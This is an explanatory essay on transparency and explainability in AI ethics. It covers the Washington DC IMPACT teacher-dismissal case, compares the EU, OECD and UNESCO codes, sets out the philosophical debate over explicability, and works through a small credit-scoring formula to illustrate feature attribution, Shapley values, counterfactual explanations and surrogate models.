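# Transparency and explainability as ethical principles for AI, and their relation to human control and autonomy

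## What do transparency and explainability mean?

Almost all codes of ethics for artificial intelligence contain the principles of transparency and explainability. Transparency means that information about an AI system is available: that it is in use, what it is for, what data it uses, how well it performs and who is accountable for it. Explainability means that it is possible to say why a system produced a particular output, or behaves as it does, in terms a given person can understand. People often demand both together, and in many disputes both are missing. A dispute over the dismissal of schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., helps to distinguish them, partly because the model involved was a fairly ordinary statistical one.

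In 2009 the city's public schools introduced IMPACT, a system that gives each teacher a yearly score. The National Research Council's *Improving Teacher Quality* (2015) describes how it worked. For teachers of mathematics and reading in grades four to eight, half the score at first came from an "individual value-added" figure calculated by the consultancy Mathematica Policy Research. Its model predicted each pupil's result on this year's test from last year's results and factors outside the teacher's control, such as poverty, attendance and special educational needs. Any difference between the class's predicted and actual results was attributed to the teacher. The district converted this figure into a percentile rank and then into a mark between 1 and 4, which it combined with classroom observations and some smaller items to give a total between 100 and 400. A teacher who scored under 200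 was rated "ineffective" and could be dismissed immediately, as could one who scored between 200 and 249 two years running.

Education Week (2012) reported that Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, had excellent observation ratings but a low value-added score, and that the district dismissed her and rejected her appeal. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) describes her failed attempts to find someone who could explain the score. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, spent months pressing Jason Kamras, the official in charge, for details of the model, and he told her to wait for a technical report. Bax asked how he could justify evaluating people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide explanation".

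The model did not decide these cases alone. Going by the figures in The Hechinger Report's *Accountable to whom*, 139 of the 165 teachers whom the district dismissed in the first round had no value-added score. The teachers who did have one had several complaints at once: they could not inspect the calculation, nobody could tell them why their own score was low, and they doubted that anyone should lose a job over such a number.

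A measure can do good on average and still be inexplicable to the people it ranks. *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint*, a 2026 working paper, counts Washington among the few places where teacher evaluation produced meaningful gains in pupils' achievement. IMPACT was still in use in the 2025–26 school year, according to the district's guidebook (DCPS, *IMPACT*, 2025). In October 2026 the city's Council was seeking proposals for a working group on educator evaluation, according to DC Day and Night News' *Notice for Request for Proposal (RFP)* (2026).

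### Disclosure without explanation, and explanation without disclosure

O'Neil calls the value-added model a closely guarded corporate secret. Mathematica's *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD*, a reply to her book, rejects this, saying that the firm had published five technical reports covering 2010 to 2014 and that anyone could download program code very similar to what it used in Washington.

When the first 26 teachers with value-added scores lost their jobs in July 2010, no technical report was available, as a Hechinger Report columnist complained at the time in *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations*. Working only from the district's guidebook, he concluded that the district was subtracting last year's test scores from this year's, even though the two scales did not overlap, since the best possible fourth-grade score was 499 and the worst possible fifth-grade score was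 500. He admitted that Mathematica might have used another method and that he had no way to tell. The National Research Council later described a different procedure, which models this year's score as a function of last year's. The columnist may therefore have been criticizing a bad description of a sounder method, but without documents neither he nor the teachers could find out. In 2015 the Council's committee still could not determine how percentile ranks were converted into marks between 1 and 4.

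By then, however, the district and its contractor had disclosed a great deal. Mathematica Policy Research's *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year* covers nine changes to the calculation and tabulates the coefficients of the mathematics and reading models. A teacher who worked through it would learn what kind of model had scored her, but probably not why her own score was low. This is transparency without explainability, as is publishing source code that no one can follow. More disclosure can even leave readers understanding less. Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, cite earlier work on a "confusion effect", in which too much information makes it harder for a reader to understand what a system does. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object more generally to equating the ability to see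 a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it.

A system can also give explanations without being transparent. Suppose a lender truthfully tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she missed two payments last year, and that it would otherwise have approved the loan. She has a clear explanation, but she may still not know that a model made the assessment, where its data came from, how often it errs or whom to complain to.

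### Secrecy and complexity

Opacity is the lack of such information, and it has at least two sources. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, separates systems whose owners keep the procedure secret from systems whose procedure is unavailable even to their designers, because it emerged from the interaction of code with complex training data. An owner can end secrecy by publishing the procedure, but this does not help when even the designers cannot follow it.

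Complexity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. Most teachers could not understand the value-added model, but a specialist commissioned by the National Research Council could review it and compare it with other states' models. Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that with machine learning, even an expert typically does not know how the system identified a pattern, or what the pattern is.

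Even a simple rule that nobody is hiding can be opaque if it is poorly communicated. In 2012–13, IMPACT gave a school administrator's classroom observations a weight of 60 percent and those of visiting "master educators" 40 percent. Any teacher could have done that calculation, but the district conceded that it had not communicated the policy clearly, in an email reproduced in HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative*. It recalculated the scores of everyone whose score the policy had lowered.

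Even for skilled people with full access to a system, there is more than one thing to know about it. The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of expertise aside and distinguishes three kinds of transparency that such people may have or lack. (Her word refers to knowledge of a system's workings, which brings it closer to explainability than the usage of most ethics codes does.)

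Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. The last stage of IMPACT was transparent in this sense. Under the 2010–11 weights, a teacher with 3.5 out of 4 for both observed teaching (weight 35) and commitment to the school (weight 10), a school-wide mark of 2.5 (weight 5) and the lowest possible value-added mark of 1 (weight 50) would score 122.5 + 35 + 12.5 + 50 = 220, which is "minimally effective". Anyone with the guidebook could see how the low value-added mark outweighed her higher marks.

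Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules. A program can apply a sound formula incorrectly. In December 2013 the district announced that an error by Mathematica had given 44 teachers the wrong rating, half of them too low and half too high. Ujifusa (2013), in *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers*, reported that one of these teachers had lost their job because of the error. Education Next's *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed Up DC IMPACT Ratings* reports that the contractor attributed it to a programming mistake. Studying the published rules would not have revealed that mistake.

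Run transparency means knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, with the actual data and hardware. Wysocki suspected that the data had distorted her score. Many of her pupils had come from a school with surprisingly high results, yet they struggled to read simple sentences, and investigators later found an unusual number of erasures on that school's answer sheets. If someone had inflated the earlier scores, her pupils would seem to have declined under her teaching even if the formula and code were correct. O'Neil writes that Kamras called the erasures "suggestive" but inconclusive and maintained that the district had treated Wysocki fairly.

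Creel argues that a system can have any one of the three without the others. Neural networks are her hardest case. A patient observer who had the weights and an input image could in principle trace every artificial neuron's response and predict how a small network will classify the image. The observer would still not know why the network classifies such images correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. People often understand the procedure that trained the network but not the procedure that the network learned.

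### Causes, motives and justifications

The question "why?" is ambiguous even when it is about a person. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) uses Bax's question to introduce an argument that institutions owe people explanations. Before making the argument, she distinguishes three things an explanation might be, using the example of Aruna, who fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport.

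A causal explanation identifies what brought about an outcome. For example, Aruna stayed at home because she was ill, and the illness was a physical cause rather than part of her reasoning. An intentional explanation gives the reasons on which someone acted, as that person saw them. Aruna might instead have stayed at home because she wanted to finish some work and thought that Myisha could take a taxi. A normative explanation gives the reasons that are meant to justify what was done. If Aruna had a fever and would have been a danger on the road, that counts in favour of staying at home whether or not she thought of it.

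In Wysocki's case, the causal explanation is that a low value-added mark, and whatever made it low, reduced her total. The intentional explanation is what the officials who built IMPACT hoped to achieve by removing low scorers. The normative explanation would have to show why a year's test results from one class are good grounds for firing someone. Bax was asking at least partly for a normative explanation with the question that began "How do you justify", and a complete technical report would not have answered it.

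### Who wants to know

What counts as a good explanation also depends on who is asking. In Taylor's hypothetical example of a car theft, an engineer interested in the physical event wants to hear about forces and broken glass, while a friend of the thief wants to know why he did it.

In writing on AI ethics, "the user" may mean any of three people. The decision subject is the person a decision is about, such as Wysocki or a loan applicant. She may want to know whether the decision rests on a mistake, how to challenge it, and how to get a different result next time. The decision-maker is the person or institution that makes the decision and may rely on an AI output to do so, such as Kamras or a doctor using a diagnostic program. The decision-maker needs to know how often the system errs, what information it leaves out, and when to overrule it. The chatbot user types a question and reads the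 reply, and often no one is deciding anything about this person. The chatbot user may want to know whether a machine wrote the reply, what it drew on, how far to trust it, and who can read the conversation afterwards. Auditors and engineers have other purposes, and Data Responsibly's *Core Aspects of Transparency* lists debugging and checking for bias among them.

Ethicists link these demands to other values, which should not be confused with transparency itself. Müller notes that the European Union's expert group on AI listed human oversight, privacy and transparency separately among its seven requirements.

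Personal autonomy is a person's ability to shape their life by their own goals and values. (Engineers use "autonomous" in a different sense, for machines that act unattended.) An explanation can modestly support personal autonomy, for example by showing a refused mortgage applicant what to change before applying again.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. Wysocki's appeal was one such arrangement. The classroom observations were another, if Mathematica is right that district leaders would have noticed value-added scores that consistently conflicted with the observations.

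Privacy covers several interests, including being let alone, keeping some things secret and controlling information about oneself. It can conflict with explanation. A complete explanation of Wysocki's score would have included her pupils' test results and which pupils were poor, had special educational needs or spoke limited English.

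## What do AI ethics codes ask for, and is explicability a principle of its own?

Most AI ethics codes are short lists of principles without the force of law. Companies, governments and research institutions published many of them in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), gathered 84 such documents, leaving out legislation and academic papers. They found some form of transparency in 73 of them, more than for any other principle, but the documents differed over what transparency meant, why it mattered and to whom it applied. *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis* mentions another review, of 36 documents, which combined transparency and explainability into one of eight principles.

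These counts are also weak evidence that many people reached the same view independently. Most of the 84 documents came from Europe, the United States and Japan, according to Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019). The drafters also borrowed from one another. Floridi and Cowls write in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019) that the European Union's expert group on AI, which included one of them, largely adopted their framework. They add that the group's guidelines then influenced those of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies.

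### Four codes compared

The EU group based its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?* (Cortese, Cozman and colleagues, 2022) quotes the paragraph on explicability. In it, the group calls for transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that are explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect, directly or indirectly. The group argues that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information. Where a model is too opaque to explain, developers may have to offer traceability, audits and clear communication about its capabilities instead. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how bad a mistake would be. The group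 contrasts a poor shopping recommendation with a parole decision.

The guidelines then turn these principles into practical requirements. The requirement that corresponds to explicability is called "transparency" and has three parts: traceability (keeping records of data and processes), explainability, and communication (telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are).

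The OECD's member countries adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024. Its Principle 1.3 covers transparency and explainability. Both versions call for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", for four purposes.

| Purpose | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding of AI systems | No details given | Adds "their capabilities and limitations" |
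| Awareness of dealing with an AI system | Includes the workplace | Unchanged |
| Understanding a result | People affected should be able to understand the "outcome"; no type of information specified | "Where feasible and useful", plain information on the sources of data or input, factors, processes and/or logic behind the "output" |
| Challenging a result | Plain information on the factors and logic, as the basis for a challenge | Information that makes a challenge possible; no type specified |

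The new text also covers data sources, limitations and generated content, but it is weaker in one way. In 2019, plain information about factors and logic was meant to help anyone the system had adversely affected to challenge the outcome. The OECD moved that information to the point about understanding and qualified it with "where feasible and useful". The point about challenges has no such qualifier, but it no longer specifies what information a person needs to challenge an outcome. A lender with an opaque model could now argue that explaining a refusal was not feasible, though it would still have to give the applicant some information to base a challenge on.

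Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, describe this change in the opposite direction, as a shift from understanding to challenging. The official text does not support that description. They also report that the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" in principle 1.2, which lists privacy and the autonomy of individuals among the values to respect. The revised OECD principles (2024) call for mechanisms to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and place traceability under accountability. The text does not connect explanation with autonomy or oversight, except through a general statement that the principles are complementary.

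UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) offers more to the person a decision is about. It says that people should know when an AI system has made or informed a decision, and be able to ask for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should have access to the reasons and be able to put their case to a member of staff who can correct the decision. UNESCO also acknowledges that transparency and explainability may need to be balanced against privacy, safety and security.

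Floridi and Cowls connect explanation with autonomy most directly. They use "explicability" to cover both intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Intelligibility is for patients and customers as well as experts such as engineers. They treat privacy as part of avoiding harm. Explicability is meant to make it possible to respect all the other principles, including autonomy.

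Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because of a model's output. All four codes support telling her something about why, but none specifies how much. "Your debts are too high for your income" might be enough, or she might need to know the threshold, the weight of each factor and the error rate for people like her. The codes give even less guidance on what the loan officer should know before accepting the model's output. Cortese and colleagues notice a similar gap in the EU guidelines, which call for explanations for everyone affected, although most available techniques suit data scientists. They also ask how transparency and explicability are meant to relate, which the quoted paragraph leaves unclear.

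### A fifth principle for bioethics

Many bioethicists work with four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared these with 47 principles from six prominent documents on AI. The four fitted well, but the paper argued that they left out the demand to understand AI decision-making and hold someone to account for it. All six documents contained this demand, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility", while only four of the documents explicitly mentioned autonomy.

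Their argument for adding explicability starts from a difference between medicine and AI. Patients who lack mental capacity lose autonomy involuntarily, whereas people who adopt AI choose to give up some of their power to decide. Respecting their autonomy therefore means letting them choose which decisions to hand over and take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. To choose well, they need to know how the AI would act in their place. The other principles also depend on understanding. People can't tell whether a system is doing good or harm without some grasp of its effects, or hold the right people responsible for a bad outcome without some idea of why it happened.

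The need to delegate wisely is a good argument for transparency about performance, but a less direct one for explainability. A hospital that knows how often a diagnostic program errs, and with which patients, knows a good deal about how the program would act in a doctor's place, even if the hospital cannot say why the program gave any particular diagnosis.

It also matters who delegates. In Washington, it was the school district that chose to rely on the value-added model, not the teachers whom the model scored. Floridi and colleagues recognize this problem when they ask whether "we" are the doctor prescribing AI or the patient receiving it, and answer that it depends on who "we" are. Their argument about delegation mainly serves the doctor, whereas their recommendation that individuals be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions is made on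 behalf of the patient.

Another difficulty is that explicability combines intelligibility with accountability, and an institution can have one without the other. For example, a bank can name the manager responsible for a model that no one there understands. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, mentions a proposal to replace explicability with the principles of control, transparency and accountability.

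### Robbins's objection and his catch

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that some decisions require an explanation but thinks it is a mistake to demand one from AI in general. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be odd to conclude from the first case that children must be explicable. Similarly, a bank should have reasons for refusing a loan whether a person or a program decides, but nobody needs a reason for a program's move in the board game Go.

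A general principle could also keep useful systems out of service. Robbins describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93 percent of cases, against 73 percent for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. He thinks that accuracy is the right test for such a program. He also claims that it cannot cause harm, since a cardiac arrest that it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest when the program gives no warning, and so miss one that they would once have caught.

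The codes partly allow for his point. Floridi and colleagues confine their recommendation to socially significant decisions, and the EU group demands more or less explanation depending on how serious a mistake would be. Robbins replies that once a code specifies which decisions need explaining, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. He is right that the need for reasons comes from the stakes, not the technology. But a bank that replaces a written lending policy with an opaque model may lose the ability to give reasons it was always obliged to give, which seems enough to justify mentioning explanation in a code about AI.

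Robbins's "catch" is a more ambitious argument. Suppose a lender's model gives a reason with every decision. If the reason is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, the lender should reject the output. If the reason is that she has little debt relative to her savings and a high income relative to her rent, the lender can accept it. To tell these apart, the lender must already know which considerations are acceptable. But then, Robbins argues, programmers could write those considerations into an ordinary rule-based program, whose reasons would be plain from the start, so a lender who could use the model's explanations would not need machine learning.

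He considers the case where a model finds a good reason that nobody had thought of, such as a link between a particular eye colour and a disease. Doctors could not use the link to justify a diagnosis until they had tested it, and once they had, programmers could add it to the rule-based program.

The problem with the catch is that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to weigh them. A lender may know that income, debt and payment history are fair grounds without knowing how much each should count, or how high an income has to be to make up for a missed payment. A model can estimate these things from past loans, much as Washington's value-added model did for factors that people had chosen. People can also recognize a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. The catch is a stronger objection to a model that uses thousands of inputs nobody has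 vetted, because its users may not know whether the reasons given for its decisions are acceptable.

Robbins holds that no one should use opaque machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation. This is stricter than the principle he rejects, since the EU group would let a developer rely on audits and records instead.

### Requirement, enabling principle or duty?

Cortese and colleagues think explainability is important but not a principle. As they read Beauchamp and Childress's framework, a principle is a general norm that supports more specific ones. Explainability draws its support from such principles, because people want it for the sake of something else. Respect for autonomy requires it when a patient has to give informed consent. Justice requires it when someone needs to check that a system treats like cases alike, and non-maleficence when someone needs to foresee harm.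 An opaque system that adjusts traffic lights may do so much good and so little harm that its opacity is no clear reason to reject it.

On this view, a hospital choosing between an accurate opaque program and a less accurate explainable one must weigh beneficence against whichever of the other three principles calls for an explanation, not against explainability itself. Ursin (2021) had already questioned the need for a fifth principle in radiology. Cortese and colleagues also point out that Floridi, one of explicability's main proponents, had in an earlier co-written paper called transparency a "pro-ethical condition" and not an ethical principle in itself.

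They disagree with Robbins about low-risk uses, because they doubt that anyone can identify these without some explanation. A program that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue might keep one group of patients waiting longer for no good reason, even though it looks harmless because every patient is eventually seen.

Performance figures can expose some problems of this kind. Robbins gives the example of a program that identifies cancerous moles better than dermatologists do but performs poorly on dark skin. He says this is a fault in its performance and has nothing to do with explanation, and comparing error rates across skin tones could indeed reveal it.

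Adams discusses a hypothetical case that is harder to deal with in this way. A hospital wants to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that it can admit them and treat the others as outpatients. The model has learned that asthma lowers the risk. In the training data, asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care. If the hospital relied on the model, it would send asthmatic patients home. Testing the model on more records from the same source would probably make it look accurate, because those patients had received the same aggressive treatment. To catch the mistake, someone has to see that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk, and know enough medicine to find this suspicious. Knowing a model's error rate therefore cannot always replace knowing its reasons. Researchers have found the same pattern in a real model.

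Adams uses the case to defend explicability as an "enabling principle", one that makes it possible to apply the other four. He accepts that it is subordinate to them, but argues that critics are wrong to reserve the word "principle" for the most general norms. Beauchamp and Childress originally placed their principles between moral theories and practical rules, where people with different theories could agree on them. He thinks explicability fits there too, because any plausible theory will hold that professionals must understand their tools to be responsible for the results. He compares it with another bioethicist's "mutuality principle", which requires people to look for ways to avoid conflicts between the four principles. That bioethicist argued that the mutuality principle does not follow from the four, even though it is about them.

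This shows that explicability can be a principle in one respectable sense of the word. It does not refute Cortese and colleagues, who could agree that an enabling norm is useful and still maintain that its authority comes from the other four principles. Adams also claims that professionals would be reckless to use tools they knew they could not understand, which is too strong as it stands. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) gives the counterexample of a pill whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors who know when to prescribe the pill do not need to explain how it works if trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

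Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something outweighs it. It applies to morally significant uses of machine learning, especially those that assess a person's abilities or character. Developers have the duty because only they can directly make a system explicable, but they share it with the organizations that commission systems and the regulators who supervise them.

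The duty has two purposes. One is to give decision subjects good grounds for trust. The system, together with the people and institutions around it, has to deserve that trust by being competent and responding to subjects' interests, because a bank might win applicants' trust with a reassuring but worthless explanation. The other purpose is to let decision-makers accept, modify or reject an output for good reasons. Cheon calls this "autonomy", meaning a professional's control over a decision rather than personal autonomy.

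Cheon uses these two purposes to answer Robbins's claim that explanations are for the person using the system. Robbins argued that telling a refused applicant about her debt would not give anyone meaningful control, because she could not judge whether the debt was high enough to justify the refusal. Cheon replies that control is only one purpose of an explanation, and that an applicant can need an explanation even if she needs other knowledge to make full use of it. Robbins partly concedes this in a footnote, where he mentions explanations that help people contest a mistake or get a better result next time.

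Greater accuracy in diagnosis, speed in an emergency or a job applicant's privacy can outweigh the duty to explain. But Cheon adds that such a trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it. A patient can agree to an unexplained diagnosis, but it is harder to see how someone calling to report a cardiac arrest could agree to such a trade-off.

### Does the label matter?

Robbins would use the program that classifies moles, since dermatologists cannot fully explain what they look for either, and he says that the only consequence of a "malignant" result is a biopsy. He overlooks the opposite error, a cancer that the program calls harmless. Cheon could also allow the program if it were accurate enough, but would still count the doctor's loss of control as a real drawback. Cortese and colleagues would ask whether its opacity threatened justice, autonomy or safety. Adams's remark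 about recklessness counts against using it. These views differ mostly over how much accuracy can make up for a lack of understanding, and someone could take any position on that question whether or not they call explicability a principle.

Whether explicability is a principle of its own affects who has the burden of justification. If it is a duty in its own right, a clinic that uses an unexplained system has to justify doing so, but if it is only something other principles sometimes require, a critic must first show that one of those principles is at stake. This difference could decide a case like the queue of scans, where nobody yet knows whether the program disadvantages anyone. But Cortese and colleagues hold that people cannot assess such risks without some explanation, which makes the difference smaller even in this case.

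Making explicability a separate principle also risks counting the same thing twice. If respect for a patient's autonomy already requires an explanation, an ethics committee that lists "autonomy" and "explicability" as two objections to an accurate program counts one loss twice. According to Adams, critics object to the independent weight a fifth principle would carry. His version is less open to this problem because it treats explicability as an enabling principle, which matters for what it does for the other four.

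Whether explicability is a principle of its own makes little difference to a refused loan applicant. It matters more to her who should receive the explanation. If only the loan officer has to receive it, the bank can comply fully without telling her anything.

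## What can an explanation of an automated decision contain?

Suppose the bank does tell the refused applicant why it turned her down. What it can tell her depends on the model, so it helps to take one small enough to write out in full. A lender gives every applicant a score:

score = 30 + 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − 0.4 × debt ratio

Income is annual, in thousands, and the debt ratio is the applicant's debts as a percentage of that income. Anyone who scores 60 or more gets the loan. This applicant earns 50,000 a year, has been in her job for four years and has a debt ratio of 30 percent, so she scores 30 + 25 + 8 − 12 = 51 and the lender refuses her.

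Real credit models usually have more inputs, and some have no formula that a person could read. But the common ways of explaining those models also work on this one, where anyone can check the results by hand.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output, always relative to some comparison, such as the average applicant. In this example, the average applicant earns 60,000, has been in the job for five years, has a debt ratio of 20 percent and scores 62. For a linear formula like this one, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calculates each share by multiplying the input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, assuming that the inputs vary independently of one another.

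| Input | Weight × (value − average) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 × (50 − 60) | −5 |
| Years in job | 2 × (4 − 5) | −2 |
| Debt ratio | −0.4 × (30 − 20) | −4 |

The shares add up to −11, the whole difference between 62 and 51. Her income cost her the most, followed by her debts.

The main reason for a refusal can change with the group the applicant is compared with. US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that the official commentary suggests for finding these reasons. A lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with all applicants, or only with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The table uses all applicants. Suppose that people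 who only just pass have an average income of 52,000, seven years in the job and a debt ratio of 25 percent, which gives a score of exactly 60. Compared with them, the applicant loses 1 point for income, 2 for debt and 6 for time in her job. So the lender could truthfully name either her income or her short time in the job as the main reason, depending on which comparison it used.

More complex models need a more general method, because an input may have no fixed weight. If the lender takes a further 6 points from anyone who has both an income under 55,000 and a debt ratio over 25 percent, the applicant scores 45, and it is unclear whether to attribute the extra penalty to her income or her debts. Shapley values, which come from game theory, resolve this by averaging. The calculation starts with the average applicant and switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time, recording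 the change in score at each step. If income is switched before debt, income lowers the score by 5 points and debt by 10. If debt is switched first, it lowers the score by 4 and income by 11. Averaged over every possible order, the contributions are −8 for income, −7 for debt and −2 for years in the job, which again add up to the whole difference between her score and the average applicant's.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up a share for each input, only Shapley values meet three reasonable conditions. The shares must sum to the output, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Each added input doubles the number of combinations to check, so software usually estimates the values.

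The proof leaves open how to treat an input that has not yet been switched. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. The "interventional" method uses values from the whole population, while the "observational" method uses values typical of people who share the inputs already switched. The observational method can give a share to something the model never used. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The observational method still gave body mass index a share because it was correlated with the inputs the model used.

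They also trained a model on past loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by their shares and then set each one to its average, one after another in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. Interventional values are therefore more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change, at least with a model like theirs. But the observational method could help a regulator notice that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic the lender left out.

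### The nearest change that would have worked

The applicant cannot tell from the shares how to get the loan. With an average income, she would have lost nothing for income but still scored only 56.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. By their definition, the explanation gives the values that led to the score and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The applicant is 9 points short, so she would have passed with an income of 68,000, or 8.5 years in the job, or a debt ratio of 7.5 percent. A combination would also have worked, such as an income of 56,000, five years in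 the job and a debt ratio of 20 percent.

The lender can find these figures just by running the model on altered inputs. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody needs to understand how the model works inside. Wachter and colleagues add that several varied counterfactuals may be more useful than the single nearest one.

It is also hard to say which change is nearest. An extra 18,000 of income and an extra 4.5 years in a job are on different scales, so the lender has to convert one into the other. Barocas and colleagues explain that software usually does this using the spread of values in the lender's own data. If one year in the job counts as 5,000 of income, the income change is equivalent to 3.6 years and is nearer. If one year counts as 3,000, the income change is equivalent to six years, and staying in the job is nearer. Two lenders with the same formula but different past customers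 could therefore give the same person different advice, and neither conversion reflects how hard she would find it to earn more or to wait.

So the lender normally chooses what to disclose. Even a well-meaning lender has to guess what would suit the applicant, and a less scrupulous one can choose what suits itself. For example, a lender that offers loans at several interest rates could tell the applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning what would get her a cheaper one.

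### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations rely on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The most important is that a person can change one input while the others stay the same. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she needs an income of 68,000, and she finds a new job that pays that much. Her years in the job fall to zero, so she scores 30 + 34 + 0 − 12 = 52 and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed a new job paying 84,000. If the explanation mentioned only income, she may not have known that changing jobs could lower her score.

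The assumption can also make the target look too hard to reach. If she stays in her job for two more years, an income of 60,000 is enough, because the extra time earns her 4 points. If she owes 15,000 and her debts stay the same, a higher income also lowers her debt ratio, so she passes at about 63,000 without spending any longer in the job.

A second assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or changing employer, and these take different amounts of time and effort. The advice also doesn't account for the rest of the person's life. Staying in a job for 8.5 years may help her credit but harm her career or health.

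Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the target may have changed by the time the applicant reaches it. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter's group suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender would have to honour even if the model had changed. The applicant may also assume that exceeding the target always helps. It does in the example, but a learned model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshot the target would be worse off.

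Disclosing more counterfactuals would give her more choice, but it would also expose the model. In this small example, an applicant who knew that the formula was linear could work out the lender's entire decision rule from three figures: 68,000, 8.5 years and 7.5 percent. Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt methods that reveal so much.

### Improving next time and contesting this time

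Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result in future. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that contesting a decision and doing better next time usually require different counterfactuals. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer's model rejects. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. Knowing about experience helps him improve his next application, but to demand that the employer reconsider, he needs to know about race. An employer that wanted to avoid trouble could truthfully tell him only about experience.

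Huang and Grote think Kenji should be able to rely on the fact about race even though it is not the nearest counterfactual, but he would have to find it first. Being a white man might have helped an applicant even if being white or being a man alone would not have. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of suspect characteristics, which means three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. This would take some of the choice of counterfactuals away from the decision-maker, but the tests could still miss the combination that matters.

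### Imitating a complicated model

Another approach is to build a simple model that imitates the complicated one and explain the simple model instead. The simple model can cover everyone or, in "local" methods, only people similar to the applicant. LIME, a widely used local method, generates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, records how the complicated model scores each one, and fits a linear formula to the scores. The formula's weights serve as the explanation.

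A related method, Anchors, produces an if-then rule. For the refused applicant, the rule might be that if someone has an income of 50,000 or less and a debt ratio of 30 percent or more, they will be refused. The lender's formula would still approve some of these people, since 8.5 years in the job can make up for the low income and high debts. If 95 percent of similar applicants have been in their jobs for less than 8.5 years, the rule is right at least 95 percent of the time.

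The danger is that the imitation may give the right answer for the wrong reason. The rule "refuse anyone who earns less than 60,000" correctly predicts this applicant's refusal. But someone who earns 50,000, has ten years in the job and has a debt ratio of 10 percent scores 71 and gets the loan. The rule has low faithfulness, meaning that it does not report what actually produced the output. (A language model's written account of its own reasoning can have the same fault.)

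Even a faithful explanation of one decision may reveal very little about a complicated model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as informative if it makes the set of models that could have produced it less complex by a standard mathematical measure. Suppose the applicant learns that she would have passed with an income of 68,000. She can conclude that 70,000 would also be enough if she knows that the score always rises with income, but if the score could change with income in any way, even 69,000 might fail.

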